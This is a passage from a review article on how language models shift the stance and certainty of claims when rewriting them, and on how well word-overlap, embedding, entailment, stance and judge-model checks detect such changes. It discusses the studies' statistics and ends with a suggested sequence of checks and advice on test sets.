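Abdulhai and colleagues base much of their case on embeddings, which they computed for each essay before and after revision and plotted in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved the essays slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into an area of the plot with no human essays.

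The size of the shift depends heavily on the prompt. With one embedding model, grammar revisions by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.039 and 0.051, while their "minimal" rewrites moved them by at least 0.24. With a second embedding model, their grammar revisions moved the essays by only 0.012 and 0.013 when the models saw just the draft. The shifts were about three times as large, 0.033 and 0.042, when the models also saw the expert's comments.

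The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model asked to correct the grammar was also given reasons to change the content. Some edits that seem to overstep a grammar request may result from these two conflicting instructions.

A large shift in the embeddings can come from a change in style without a change in meaning. In their general revisions, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives than the students had. Putting every essay into the same formal style would move all the embeddings in the same direction, even if every claim stayed the same. Losing some of the pronouns could change the meaning, since "I think" can be a hedge, but the embeddings don't separate those pronouns from the rest.

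A small shift also doesn't show that the claims kept their meaning. The edit that swapped the drawbacks and the benefits was a grammar revision, and grammar revisions moved the essays least. Swapping two ideas in one sentence should hardly affect the embedding of a 500-word essay. To learn how often the models changed a student's conclusion, one has to compare the conclusions themselves. For the edited essays, Abdulhai and colleagues give selected examples, which show that a model can reverse an argument when asked to correct the grammar, but not how often this happens.

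### A consistent push in short posts

In a second experiment, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured which way nine models shifted short human-written texts on 13 contested topics, from abortion to school uniforms. Eight of the models have downloadable weights and come from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen and GPT families. The ninth is OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In one task, the models turned one-sentence arguments into social media posts. In the other, which is closer to claim optimisation, they improved existing Twitter posts.

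The general instructions told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The specific request was to improve the post, write a more polished version or make it "more engaging". Asking for a more engaging post gives a model some reason to strengthen what the user wrote.

To measure the opinion in a text, Tsirtsis and colleagues used five classifiers per topic, each with a different embedding model. Each classifier computes the average embedding *f* of human texts in favour of the topic and the average embedding *a* of those against it. The score of a new text with embedding *v* is

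score = 1 / (1 + exp( −(cos(*v*, *f*) − cos(*v*, *a*)) / *T* )),

where *T* sets how sharply the score reacts. A text equally close to both averages gets 0.5, and one much closer to the texts in favour gets nearly 1. The final score is a weighted average over the five classifiers, which together put 87% of the Twitter posts on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the score after it minus the score before.

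When Gemma 3 12B improved the Twitter posts, it moved the average score towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion, climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, though the bias was not significant for a few combinations of model and topic. A small shift like this matters more when the same model edits posts for many users.

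Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models to write their own statements on each topic. The opinions in these statements correlated moderately (0.41) with the bias of the edits, accounting for about 17% of the variation (0.41² ≈ 0.17), though the data points are not independent because they share models and topics. Atheism is again an exception, because the models wrote positively about it themselves but tended to push other people's posts against it. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's stated opinions to predict how it will edit.

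Polishing alone could change the score, because the score measures how confidently the classifiers can identify a text's stance, not how strongly the author feels. One person asked Clinton's campaign to stop emailing but added the hashtag "stillvotingforyou", and that message scored 0.72. Qwen's version, which includes "Can't wait to vote for you", scored 0.98. Part of the increase reflects the enthusiasm Qwen added, but any version that made the support easier to recognise would have scored higher.

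If polishing only made each post clearer, it would raise the scores of posts in favour and lower the scores of posts against. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the two effects should roughly cancel out, so clarity alone doesn't explain a consistent shift in one direction.

Tone might explain some of these shifts. Posts moved in favour of both Trump and Clinton, which is hard to attribute to a political leaning but would happen if a model made every post warmer. A warmer tone could also move posts against atheism, because many of the posts on that side are prayers and Bible verses. One person had been asked about becoming a vicar so often that they wrote, "I'm scared it might actually happen". In Gemma's version, the writer is "half-convinced it's my destiny" and asks for prayers. The score moved further against atheism, from 0.23 to 0.06, although neither version discusses whether God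 exists.

Tsirtsis and colleagues checked that the score responds to political content. They told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, in seven steps, and the bias moved in the expected direction. The test shows that the score can detect a change of opinion, but it doesn't show how much of the bias under the neutral prompt is opinion and how much is tone. A comparison with posts polished by human editors would help separate the two.

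### Posts that changed sides

The main analysis excludes every rewrite that the classifiers placed on the opposite side from the original. Tsirtsis and colleagues reason that users would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts their own view. Excluding these rewrites makes sense for estimating the bias that gets past an attentive user, but it removes the worst failures. An appendix reports how common they were, and the table shows the percentages for two of the models on the Twitter posts.

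| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against → for | Gemma 3 12B, for → against | gpt-5.6-luna, against → for | gpt-5.6-luna, for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

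By this measure, Gemma reversed the stance of more than half of the posts against feminism, despite the instruction to keep the meaning. The classifiers make mistakes, so some of these reversals are probably not real, but others are clear from the published examples. Someone wrote "We all know #AbortionIsMurder", and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model returned a post about respect and dignity with the hashtag "ProChoice". Someone else asked whether the country was so desperate as to consider "a 60+ woman as president", and Qwen's version presented her age as a sign of resilience and wisdom.

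Sarcasm seems to cause some of the reversals, because a rewriter that misses it in a short post can produce the opposite claim even if it does everything else correctly. One post about cracking ice called it "SO ALARMING" and ended with the hashtag "climatechangehoax". Ministral rewrote the post as a sincere warning, adding that "new research" showed thinning ice and replacing the hashtag with "ClimateAction".

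The reversals mostly go in the same direction as the bias in the main analysis, and including them doesn't change the overall pattern. For a developer, the main analysis is more relevant if users check each rewrite, but the reversed posts also matter if the system publishes or stores rewrites automatically.

### From a stance to an argument and back

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested whether a position survives when one person uses a model to write an argument and another uses a model to read it. They took 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree and disagree strongly. Given a proposition and a stance, a model wrote an argument of up to 100 words. The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read the argument and chose the stance it expressed. Liu and colleagues repeated this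 100 times for each proposition and stance.

The results for one proposition form a transition matrix with five rows and five columns. The entry *T*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that the model reads stance *j* in an argument it wrote from stance *i*. If every stance survived, the entries on the diagonal would all be 1 and the others 0. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal entries over all five stances and all propositions:

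SPR = average over propositions of (*T*<sub>11</sub> + *T*<sub>22</sub> + *T*<sub>33</sub> + *T*<sub>44</sub> + *T*<sub>55</sub>) / 5.

Under the default prompts, the nine models in the study scored from 0.438 (GPT-3.5) to 0.686 (GPT-4.1), compared with 0.2 for random guessing. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.593.

Most of the drift follows three patterns. In polarisation, the model reads a moderate stance as a strong one on the same side. In flipping, it reads a stance as one on the opposite side. In deviation from neutrality, it reads a neutral argument as taking a side. The table breaks down the results for GPT-5.4, and its last column gives the results with the best remedy that Liu and colleagues tried.

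| Stance given | Same stance | Stronger, same side | Opposite side | Same stance, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | – | 0.2% | 96.1% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 7.6% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | – | – | 60.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.1% | 66.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | – | 1.1% | 91.8% |

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong stances and almost never preserved moderate ones. A reader who called every one-sided argument strong and every balanced one neutral would score exactly 0.6, close to GPT-5.4's 0.593. If only the side counts, not the strength, GPT-5.4 preserved the position about 92% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 95%. Whether these models do badly depends on how much the difference between "agree" and "agree strongly" matters. It matters a good deal for debate claims because it is often the difference between "may" and "will".

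The remedies Liu and colleagues tried on GPT-4o mini had little effect. They gave it worked examples, shuffled the options, had it name the stance before choosing a letter, and had it check its own work. The preservation rate stayed between 0.56 and 0.59, compared with 0.57 by default.

With GPT-5.4, checking helped more. Telling the model to compare its argument with the stance, and its reading with the argument, raised the rate from 0.593 to 0.613. Asking it to check as an impartial third party raised the rate to 0.637. When the researchers also increased reasoning effort from the default to medium, the rate rose to 0.775. The extra reasoning made the model better at moderate stances but lowered the rate for neutral arguments from 72% to 61%.

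This test covers writing from a stance rather than rewriting, because the model sees only a label such as "agree" and never an author's text. People also use that label inconsistently, and a short text that argues only one side may sound strong whatever the writer intended. A rewriting model can copy the hedges in the author's text, but it gets no label, so it first has to identify the stance correctly from the text.

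The model that reads the argument can also cause the drift. To separate the two steps, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 arguments by GPT-5.4 on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance. The results differed sharply between the moderate stances:

- For "disagree", most people read all 20 arguments as the intended moderate disagreement. GPT-5.4 read all 20 as strong disagreement. The writing was fine and the reading was wrong.
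- For "agree", most people read all 20 arguments as disagreeing. In one of them, GPT-5.4 had written that "AI should not be abandoned", the opposite of the stance it was supposed to support. Here the writing itself had gone wrong.

The human majority thought that 5 of the 20 neutral arguments took a side, and GPT-5.4's reading differed from the majority's in 13 cases.

The result for "disagree" comes from a single, unusual proposition. Across all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 flipped 8% of the "agree" arguments, not 100%. If the "disagree" result held for other propositions, much of the polarisation would come from the reader rather than the writer. The preservation rate is therefore best seen as a measure of writing and reading together, and it probably overstates how much models harden a claim when they write.

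### Neutral essays and extreme arguments

Another result seems to contradict the drift towards extremes. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and 55 to write with optional access to GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among people who wrote without one.

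This is a relative increase, not a difference in percentage points. A rise from 20% to about 34%, for example, would be that large. It is also based on only 27 heavy users, since the other 28 of the 55 people with access used the model lightly or not at all.

A more serious problem is that people chose how heavily to use the model, since only access to it was randomly assigned. Someone without a firm view on money and happiness has more reason to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 people would have kept the benefit of random assignment, though light users would have diluted any effect. The heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice than people without a model did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

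The model probably contributed to the essays' neutrality. When one participant asked it how money leads to happiness, a question that presupposes that it does, the model replied that the relationship was "complex and multifaceted" and listed qualifications at the end. That participant used the reply to argue that money can lead to happiness, but someone who pasted it would have submitted a neutral essay.

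Wording can also soften when people use a model lightly. Another participant had drafted the sentence "money is not needed for happiness" and asked the model for feedback twice. In the final essay, money is "not strictly necessary". It's unclear whether the participant or the model chose the new wording. The change in meaning is small, because the draft already went on to ask whether people who are very worried about their bills can create happy moments. Abdulhai and colleagues compared embeddings and found that essays by light users, including this participant, resembled those written without a model.

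Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini. When it had to argue for "agree", 59% of its arguments came out as "agree strongly" and only 11% as "agree". The same model thus produced balanced text for people who asked it an open question and one-sided text when it had a side to defend. The trial also sorted essays only into for, against and neutral, so it would have missed any essay that became more extreme without changing sides.

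A debate claim usually takes a side already, so a rewriter is more likely to harden a cautious claim than to make a firm one neutral. But the prompt can reverse this. The models trained to make arguments more appropriate were rewarded for openness to other views, and they sometimes neutralised what people had written.

Huber and Niklaus also found a shift towards neutral, but only in tone. The average sentiment of their texts fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. Abdulhai and colleagues found that general revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. These results are compatible in principle, because positive and negative words can both increase while their balance barely changes. Neither result measures whether the author's position became more neutral, since a sentence can be mixed in tone but firm in stance, as in "We must ban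 these wonderful cars".

### Differences between models

GPT-5.6-luna, the newest model in the four studies, reversed far fewer posts than most of the others. It turned 19% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, compared with 42% for the largest Llama model and 61% for Gemma 3 12B. Only gpt-oss-20b, an open model from the same company, had a lower rate, at 17%. This is encouraging, but 19% is still a lot for a model told to keep the meaning.

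Newer and larger models are not reliably better at preserving stances. Under the default settings, GPT-5.4 preserved them less often than the older GPT-4.1, mainly because it read or wrote "agree" as "agree strongly". Among the Qwen models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, the one with 32 billion parameters reversed the stance of 36% of posts opposing feminism, compared with 30% for the one with 8 billion.

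Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Switching GPT-5.4 to medium reasoning effort raised its preservation rate by 0.14, more than the gap between it and GPT-4.1. Results at default settings may therefore understate what the models can do, and they are a weak basis for predicting how the strongest models of late 2026 would edit a claim.

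## Checking whether a rewrite kept the meaning

A meaning check compares a claim with its rewrite to determine whether the two mean the same thing. It can approve a rewrite that changed the meaning (a false approval) or reject one that kept it (a false rejection). The available checks range from counting shared words, which costs almost nothing, to paying about ten people to compare the texts, which costs roughly two dollars per claim.

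A good check should reject a rewrite that changes "Cell phone radiation may cause cancer" to "Cell phone radiation causes cancer", because dropping "may" rules out the possibility that the radiation is harmless. It should approve "Radiation from mobile phones could be carcinogenic", which makes the original claim in other words.

### Shared words and embeddings

The simplest checks measure word overlap. The Jaccard index, for example, divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. If forms like "cause" and "causes" count as one word, the bad rewrite scores 0.83 (five of six words shared) and the good rewrite scores 0.18 (two of eleven). Any threshold low enough for the good rewrite to pass therefore lets the bad one pass too.

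*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found the same pattern in short software and clinical instructions. Reversed instructions had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, while faithful paraphrases had about 0.06. Reversing or weakening a sentence usually takes a change of a word or two, but restating it can change nearly every word.

Scores that count shared word sequences have a similar problem. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested several scores on reports of spinal scans. Paraphrasing a report lowered BLEU, one such score, by 14.2%. Reversing a negation lowered it by only 6.6%, and swapping one anatomical location for another lowered it by 5.3%.

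Embedding similarity can miss changes in meaning, even though it can recognise that "could" and "may" are close. Frias audited a component of a working software system that compared rewritten instructions with the originals and flagged any with a cosine similarity below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 rewrites whose meaning had changed, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Even the best threshold, chosen with the answers known, had a balanced accuracy of less than 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50.

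The component did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities. In one of the two test sets, every instruction weakened to "should" scored closer to its original than any of the five faithful rewrites did. This is a problem for debate claims, where changing "causes" to "may cause" is just as small an edit.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about grants that "may be available" with a version in which they "may very well be available". The cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98. Belem and colleagues had models make scientific findings sound more or less certain by changing a few words, and the median cosine similarity stayed close to 1. They reasonably took this as a sign that the rest of the meaning was intact, but it also means a developer can't use the score to detect a change in certainty.

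Embeddings do capture some meaning, though. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the best two of nine embedding setups ranked the paraphrase closer to the original 79% to 90% of the time. But the best threshold depended on how much of the wording had changed, which a fixed threshold doesn't account for. Frias's data are also limited, with ten pairs in each category of the main test and labels from one annotator.

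BERTScore has two parts:

- Precision is the average similarity between each word of the rewrite and its closest match in the original.
- Recall is the average similarity between each word of the original and its closest match in the rewrite.

The usual score, F1, combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). In the cell phone example, only "may" lacks a close match, so recall falls a little and precision hardly changes. Adding a conclusion mainly lowers precision, while dropping a point mainly lowers recall, so a developer learns more from the two separate scores than from F1.

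BERTScore also handles numbers poorly. *FinNuE* (2025) tested it on financial sentences with altered figures. Even in an easy version of the test, it failed to rank the numerically closest variant above the furthest one in nearly 8% of cases. A version of the underlying model trained on financial text did no better.

All these scores can flag a rewrite that has changed the subject, like the one that turned a claim about flexible schedules into one about universal basic income, but even a high score isn't good grounds for approving a rewrite. The reward-trained rewriters that had to keep similarity high relied on the same kind of measure.

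### Entailment in both directions

Entailment has a direction, so it is better suited to detecting small changes in commitment. *Propaganda AI* (2025) counts two texts as equivalent only if each entails the other. This two-way test rejects the bad rewrite, which entails the original but isn't entailed by it. A developer who tests only whether the rewrite entails the original would approve it. The table shows what a perfect entailment model would find for several kinds of change.

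| Change | Original entails rewrite | Rewrite entails original |
|---|---|---|
| "may cause" → "causes" | No | Yes |
| "causes" → "may cause" | Yes | No |
| A new conclusion added | No | Yes |
| One of two points dropped | Yes | No |
| "Vaccinated adults" → "Adults" | No | Yes |
| Stance reversed | No | No |
| Faithful rewording | Yes | Yes |

Which direction fails also indicates how the meaning changed. If only the first fails, the rewrite commits the author to more than the original did, and if only the second fails, it commits the author to less. Dropping a word can cause either change. For example, dropping "vaccinated" strengthens the claim by making it cover more people.

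Researchers used entailment to choose between rewrites before anyone had defined claim optimisation. *ENTRUST* (Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan, 2021) presents a system that replaces partisan or frightening words in an argument with words that inspire more trust. Like the first claim optimisation system, it uses BART to sample several rewrites. An entailment model then scores each rewrite against the original, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In one argument, BART without this step changed "soft power" to "military strength", which is nearly the opposite, while the full system changed it to "diplomatic communication".

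Crowdworkers rated how well the rewrites of 150 arguments preserved the meaning. The entailment step took little extra work and raised the average rating from 3.00 to 3.30 out of 5, compared with 3.63 for rewrites by human experts.

The system picks the best candidate without requiring it to meet a minimum standard, so it returns a rewrite even when every candidate has changed the meaning. In one published example, a sentence mentions a memorandum justifying the US government's "targeted killing" of people linked to terrorism. The system changed "targeted killing" to "extrajudicial execution", which usually implies that the killings were unlawful.

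Real entailment models fall well short of the results in the table. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026), an entailment model used to detect paraphrases was right on 85% of 400 hand-labelled items, while GPT-4 was right on 98%. Frias found that an entailment model ranked faithful rewrites above changed ones 83% of the time on one set of instructions, but only 53% on a separately written set. The second set had only 40 texts, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 71%. Still, a developer who had tested the model on the first set alone would have trusted it too much.

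Two-way entailment can also reject rewrites that many people would accept. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions. When the question was who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the shortest answer was "Charles Darwin." and the longest was a full sentence that included the year of publication. An entailment model gave the pairs an average score of only 0.291, because the longer answers contain details that don't follow from the shorter ones.

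This is a false rejection for a question-answering system, but the verdict is partly right for a claim rewriter, because an added date is a new assertion that could be false. The pair also shows why context matters, since "Charles Darwin." asserts nothing without the question, just as the Kialo reply "Mostly the mothers, too." asserts little without the previous claim. A developer should therefore include the previous claim on both sides of the entailment test.

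### Stance and questions

A stance check classifies the position that the original and the rewrite each take on the same proposition, then compares the two. It should catch a rewrite that turns a post against abortion into one in favour, but it would probably miss a change from "may cause" to "causes", because the claim stays on the same side.

A five-point scale could in theory show the difference as a move from "agree" to "agree strongly", but the models that Liu and colleagues tested were too unreliable on moderate stances. Eight of the nine recovered at least one of the five stances less than 30% of the time, and most of them did worst on "agree" or "disagree". These figures include mistakes in writing the argument as well as in reading it. A cautious developer would use a stance check only to check whether a rewrite has switched sides.

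Even a reported change of side can be a false alarm. The classifiers in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study put 87% of Twitter posts on the correct side. If a classifier this accurate made independent mistakes on the original and the rewrite, it would report a change of side for about 23% of faithful rewrites (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). The real rate should be lower, because a classifier tends to make the same mistakes on similar texts.

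In a question-answering check, a model writes questions about one text, answers them from both texts and compares the answers. Questions about the rewrite can reveal additions, because the original doesn't contain the answers, and questions about the original can reveal omissions. The result depends on which questions the model writes. "What is linked to cancer?" gets the answer "cell phone radiation" from both versions of the example claim, but "Is the link certain or only possible?" gets different answers. A check for debate claims therefore needs fixed questions about certainty, frequency, scope and cause.

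In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) looked for false alarms in six measures of whether a source supports a summary. Two use entailment, and another evaluates summaries through a series of questions. The researchers reworded summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers in seven ways that should not affect their accuracy, such as paraphrasing or replacing words with synonyms. A reliable measure would give the same score before and after the rewording.

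All six scores changed when GPT-4o reworded the summaries. Logically equivalent negations, such as "did not succeed" for "failed", were a particular problem. The question-based measure, UniEval, mishandled them in all three kinds of text. MiniCheck, one of the steadier measures, also handled them poorly, especially in legal texts. The effects may differ in size for single claims, which are easier to check than long documents. The researchers used an entailment model rather than people to check that the facts were unchanged, so some of the lower scores could reflect real mistakes in the reworded summaries.

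### Asking a judge model

A general-purpose language model can read the original and the rewrite and judge whether they mean the same thing. This costs more than running a small entailment model, but a developer can tell the model what to look for, such as a change in certainty. Kaliutau cites a 2026 paper by Nnamdi and colleagues on "epistemic erosion" as evidence that model summaries and rewrites can shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text.

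Belem and colleagues tried several ways of measuring such shifts. Scoring each text separately and subtracting the scores worked badly. One classifier gave a certainty score of 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. The first score was already so high that the stronger wording could barely raise it.

Comparing the texts directly worked much better. The researchers prompted GPT-5.4 mini to reason step by step and then choose the more certain text, and they ran each comparison in both orders. The model detected 99 of 100 planted decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. It was less accurate on unchanged pairs, calling only 62 of 100 a tie. For 25 of the others, the two orders gave different results, and for the remaining 13, both orders gave the same text as more certain.

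Treating mismatched verdicts as ties would cut the false alarms to 13 in 100, but it would also miss 9% of the increases, such as changing "may cause" to "causes". Most of these planted changes took only about two to four word edits and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, while a rewriter usually changes much more.

### The same change inside a rewritten passage

Kaliutau's audit, which ran on November 24 and 25, 2026, tested whether judges still reject a changed commitment when the text around it has changed too. It used 80 passages of 47 to 262 words. A single annotator chose one change for each: 40 affected possibility or necessity, 29 frequency or quantity words, and 11 precision. Four models then judged each passage under three conditions:

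- **Bare edit.** The passage contained the planted change and was otherwise identical to the original.
- **Rewritten passage.** Gemma 4 31B reworded everything except the sentence with the planted change, which it had to copy exactly.
- **Rewritten passage with checklist.** The judge saw the same rewritten passage, but its prompt also listed what to check: factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and cause.

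In each call, the judge also saw two control texts. It was supposed to approve one, which differed from the original only in its heading, and reject the other, which contradicted the original.

The table shows how many changed passages each judge wrongly approved. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points, using only passages with a valid verdict in both conditions.

| Judge | Bare edit | Rewritten | With checklist | Effect of rewriting | Effect of checklist |
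|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | +35.1 | −54.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | +23.3 | −24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | +60.0 | −76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | +34.2 | −34.2 |

Rewriting the surrounding text made every judge more lenient, and the checklist more than offset this for two of them. No passage with valid verdicts in both conditions went against either trend. GLM rejected every bare edit but approved 23% of the rewritten passages, so testing a judge only on bare edits can make it look much safer than it is.

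A judge could detect the planted change and still approve the passage. One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the change replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit but then approved the rewritten passage, even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same passage because of that change.

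In this case DeepSeek detected the difference but treated it as unimportant, much as the lenient instructions for the first claim optimisation system allowed human raters to do. The basic prompt only required a judgement on whether a passage preserved the meaning. Under the checklist, changed certainty makes a passage inadmissible "even if the overall topic and gist match". Some of the checklist's benefit probably comes from this stricter definition rather than from closer reading.

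It's hard to tell how common such cases are. Kaliutau searched the explanations that models gave when they wrongly approved a rewritten passage. Both the old and the new qualifier appeared in 13 of Qwen's 27 explanations, 8 of DeepSeek's 60, 5 of GLM's 18 and none of Gemma's 61. Some of these explanations may use the words for another reason.

A review of 24 rewritten passages found that 20 had another possible change of meaning besides the planted one. This makes the false approvals look worse, since the judges had more reasons to reject those passages. But it also weakens the evidence for the checklist, because a judge could have rejected a passage for one of the other changes and still missed the planted one.

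The audit's largest gap is that it included no faithful full paraphrases, so it can't show how many good rewrites the checklist would block. A judge that rejected every reworded text would have made no false approvals and handled both controls correctly. The only hint is that GLM accepted fewer harmless heading changes with the checklist (69 of 77) than without it (74 of 78).

The audit also relied on one annotator, one rewriter and one family of prompts. Of the 960 planned verdicts, 36 were missing, and only three of the eight comparisons met all the standards Kaliutau set in advance for missing data and controls. This doesn't change the main result, because every effect would have kept its direction whatever the missing verdicts had been. The size of the effect is uncertain for single-sentence claims, which have little surrounding text.

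### What people add

People can compare the two texts side by side, and researchers usually test automatic checks against their judgement. That judgement isn't very reliable for small changes. In Belem and colleagues' study, 129 people compared the certainty of the texts in 240 pairs, and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25). GPT-5.4 mini's ratings correlated more closely with the average human opinion than a typical participant's did (0.47 against 0.34).

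People agree more when there is a clear change to find. Three of the researchers labelled 150 pairs from the set with planted changes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.74 for increases and decreases in certainty but only 0.22 for unchanged pairs. A person who reports a small shift in certainty may therefore be responding to a harmless difference in wording. Developers need several opinions on doubtful cases.

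Each participant got $4 for 20 comparisons, or 20 cents per comparison. With about eleven opinions on each pair, checking a pair costs a little over $2. That is too expensive for every rewrite in a large dataset, but cheap for a test set. Unlike a hired rater, an author checking their own claim knows what they meant, but the author may still miss a change.

### How many changed rewrites remain

Even a fairly good check leaves some changed rewrites among those it approves. How many depends on how often the rewriter changes the meaning in the first place. If *b* is the share of rewrites with a changed meaning, *f* the false approval rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then the share of approved rewrites with a changed meaning is

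*b* · *f* / ( *b* · *f* + (1 − *b*) · (1 − *r*) ).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rewrites changed the meaning. Suppose also that the check passes 27 of every 78 changed rewrites, as Qwen did in the audit without the checklist, and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It then approves about 35 changed rewrites and 855 good ones, so 3.9% of the approved rewrites have a changed meaning. It also rejects about 110, of which 45 were good.

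The table repeats the calculation with other starting rates and with two other judges from the audit. The 5% false rejection rate is an assumption throughout, because the audit didn't measure it.

| Changed before the check | Qwen, no checklist | DeepSeek, no checklist | Gemma, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 17.0% | 5.9% |
| 40% | 19.5% | 35.4% | 14.3% |

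DeepSeek's check without the checklist is barely worth running, since it only lowers the rate from 10% to 8.4%. A starting rate of 10% may also be optimistic. Belem and colleagues' judge marked between 37.5% and 64% of model paraphrases of scientific findings as changing the certainty. The average fell from 50.6% to 40.1% when the models were told to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the certainty. The judge sometimes marks differences that aren't there, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower, but instructing the rewriter clearly doesn't replace a check.

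Retrying after a rejection also raises the chance that a rewrite with a changed meaning will pass. Some claims, such as those whose main flaw is overstatement, are hard to improve without changing their meaning. Suppose every rewrite of such a claim changes the meaning, and the check passes each one with a probability of 27/78. If the verdicts are independent, at least one of three attempts will pass about 72% of the time. A system should therefore limit the number of attempts and return the original claim if none passes.

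### An order for the checks

No study has tested a full sequence of checks on debate claims. The evidence favours using cheap checks to find problems and leaving approval to stronger ones:

1. Compare the words and flag any change to a negation, number, causal verb, or word for certainty, frequency or scope. This catches "may cause" becoming "causes" at almost no cost. It will miss hedges in unusual wording, so the absence of a flag proves little.
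2. Reject rewrites with a very low embedding similarity, which have probably changed the subject. A high similarity shouldn't count as approval.
3. Test entailment in both directions, with the previous claim as context, and check whether the stance has changed sides. Pass any failures to the judge as warnings, because these models make too many mistakes to have the final word.
4. Give a judge model the original, the rewrite and a checklist of commitments. Ask it to quote every difference it finds before giving a verdict, and run it in both orders.
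5. Send flagged or disputed rewrites to a person, along with a random sample of the approved ones. Without that sample, the developer would never see the false approvals.

The checklist has the best direct evidence of any step, from Kaliutau's audit. An earlier study by Kaliutau also tried comparing the two texts word by word, but the checklist reduced false approvals more. Keeping the original phrase next to the edited one, as Kaliutau recommends, makes the last step quicker.

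A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each wrongly approve a third of the rewrites that change the meaning, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only a ninth of them. But all four judges in the audit became more lenient under the same condition, which suggests that their mistakes overlap.

### Testing a check with planted changes

A developer can measure a check's error rates by testing it on deliberate changes whose effect on meaning is already known. The test should use claims like those the system will handle and report results separately for each kind of change, since an average can hide a complete failure on one kind. *Sentence Smith* (2025) automates some of this by turning a sentence into a graph of its meaning, altering the graph and generating a new sentence from it. The method suits changes such as negation, but its graphs don't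 capture some aspects of scope and tense. For "may" and "will", replacing the words directly, as Kaliutau did, is simpler and safer.

Frias recommends making four versions of each original:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | A light edit | A full paraphrase |
| **Changed meaning** | One planted word | The planted change in a reworded text |

Leaving out half of the table can produce misleading results. When Frias compared only changed texts in similar wording with faithful texts in different wording, most of the embedding setups ranked every changed text closer to the original than every faithful one. With all four versions, the same setups ranged from slightly worse than chance to fairly good. The full paraphrases could also be used to measure the false rejection rate, which Kaliutau's audit lacks.

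Someone other than the check's developer should write part of the test set. Frias tried to fix the embedding check by accounting for word overlap. The revised check had a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on one test set but 0.533 on a second, which was written separately from Frias's other texts. Frias also looked at the test suites of four widely used software components that rely on embedding similarity, and none contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite meanings.

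The test set has to be large enough for a low error count to mean something. If a check makes no false approvals on *n* planted changes, its true false approval rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>,

which is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*. Qwen's perfect result on 78 passages with the checklist is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3.8% on similar passages. For precision, the audit had only 11 passages, and a perfect result on those would leave room for a rate of 24%. To show that a check misses fewer than 1% of the changes from "may" to "will", a developer would need about 300 planted examples of that change alone, without a single miss.

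## Reusing rewritten claims as input and as training data

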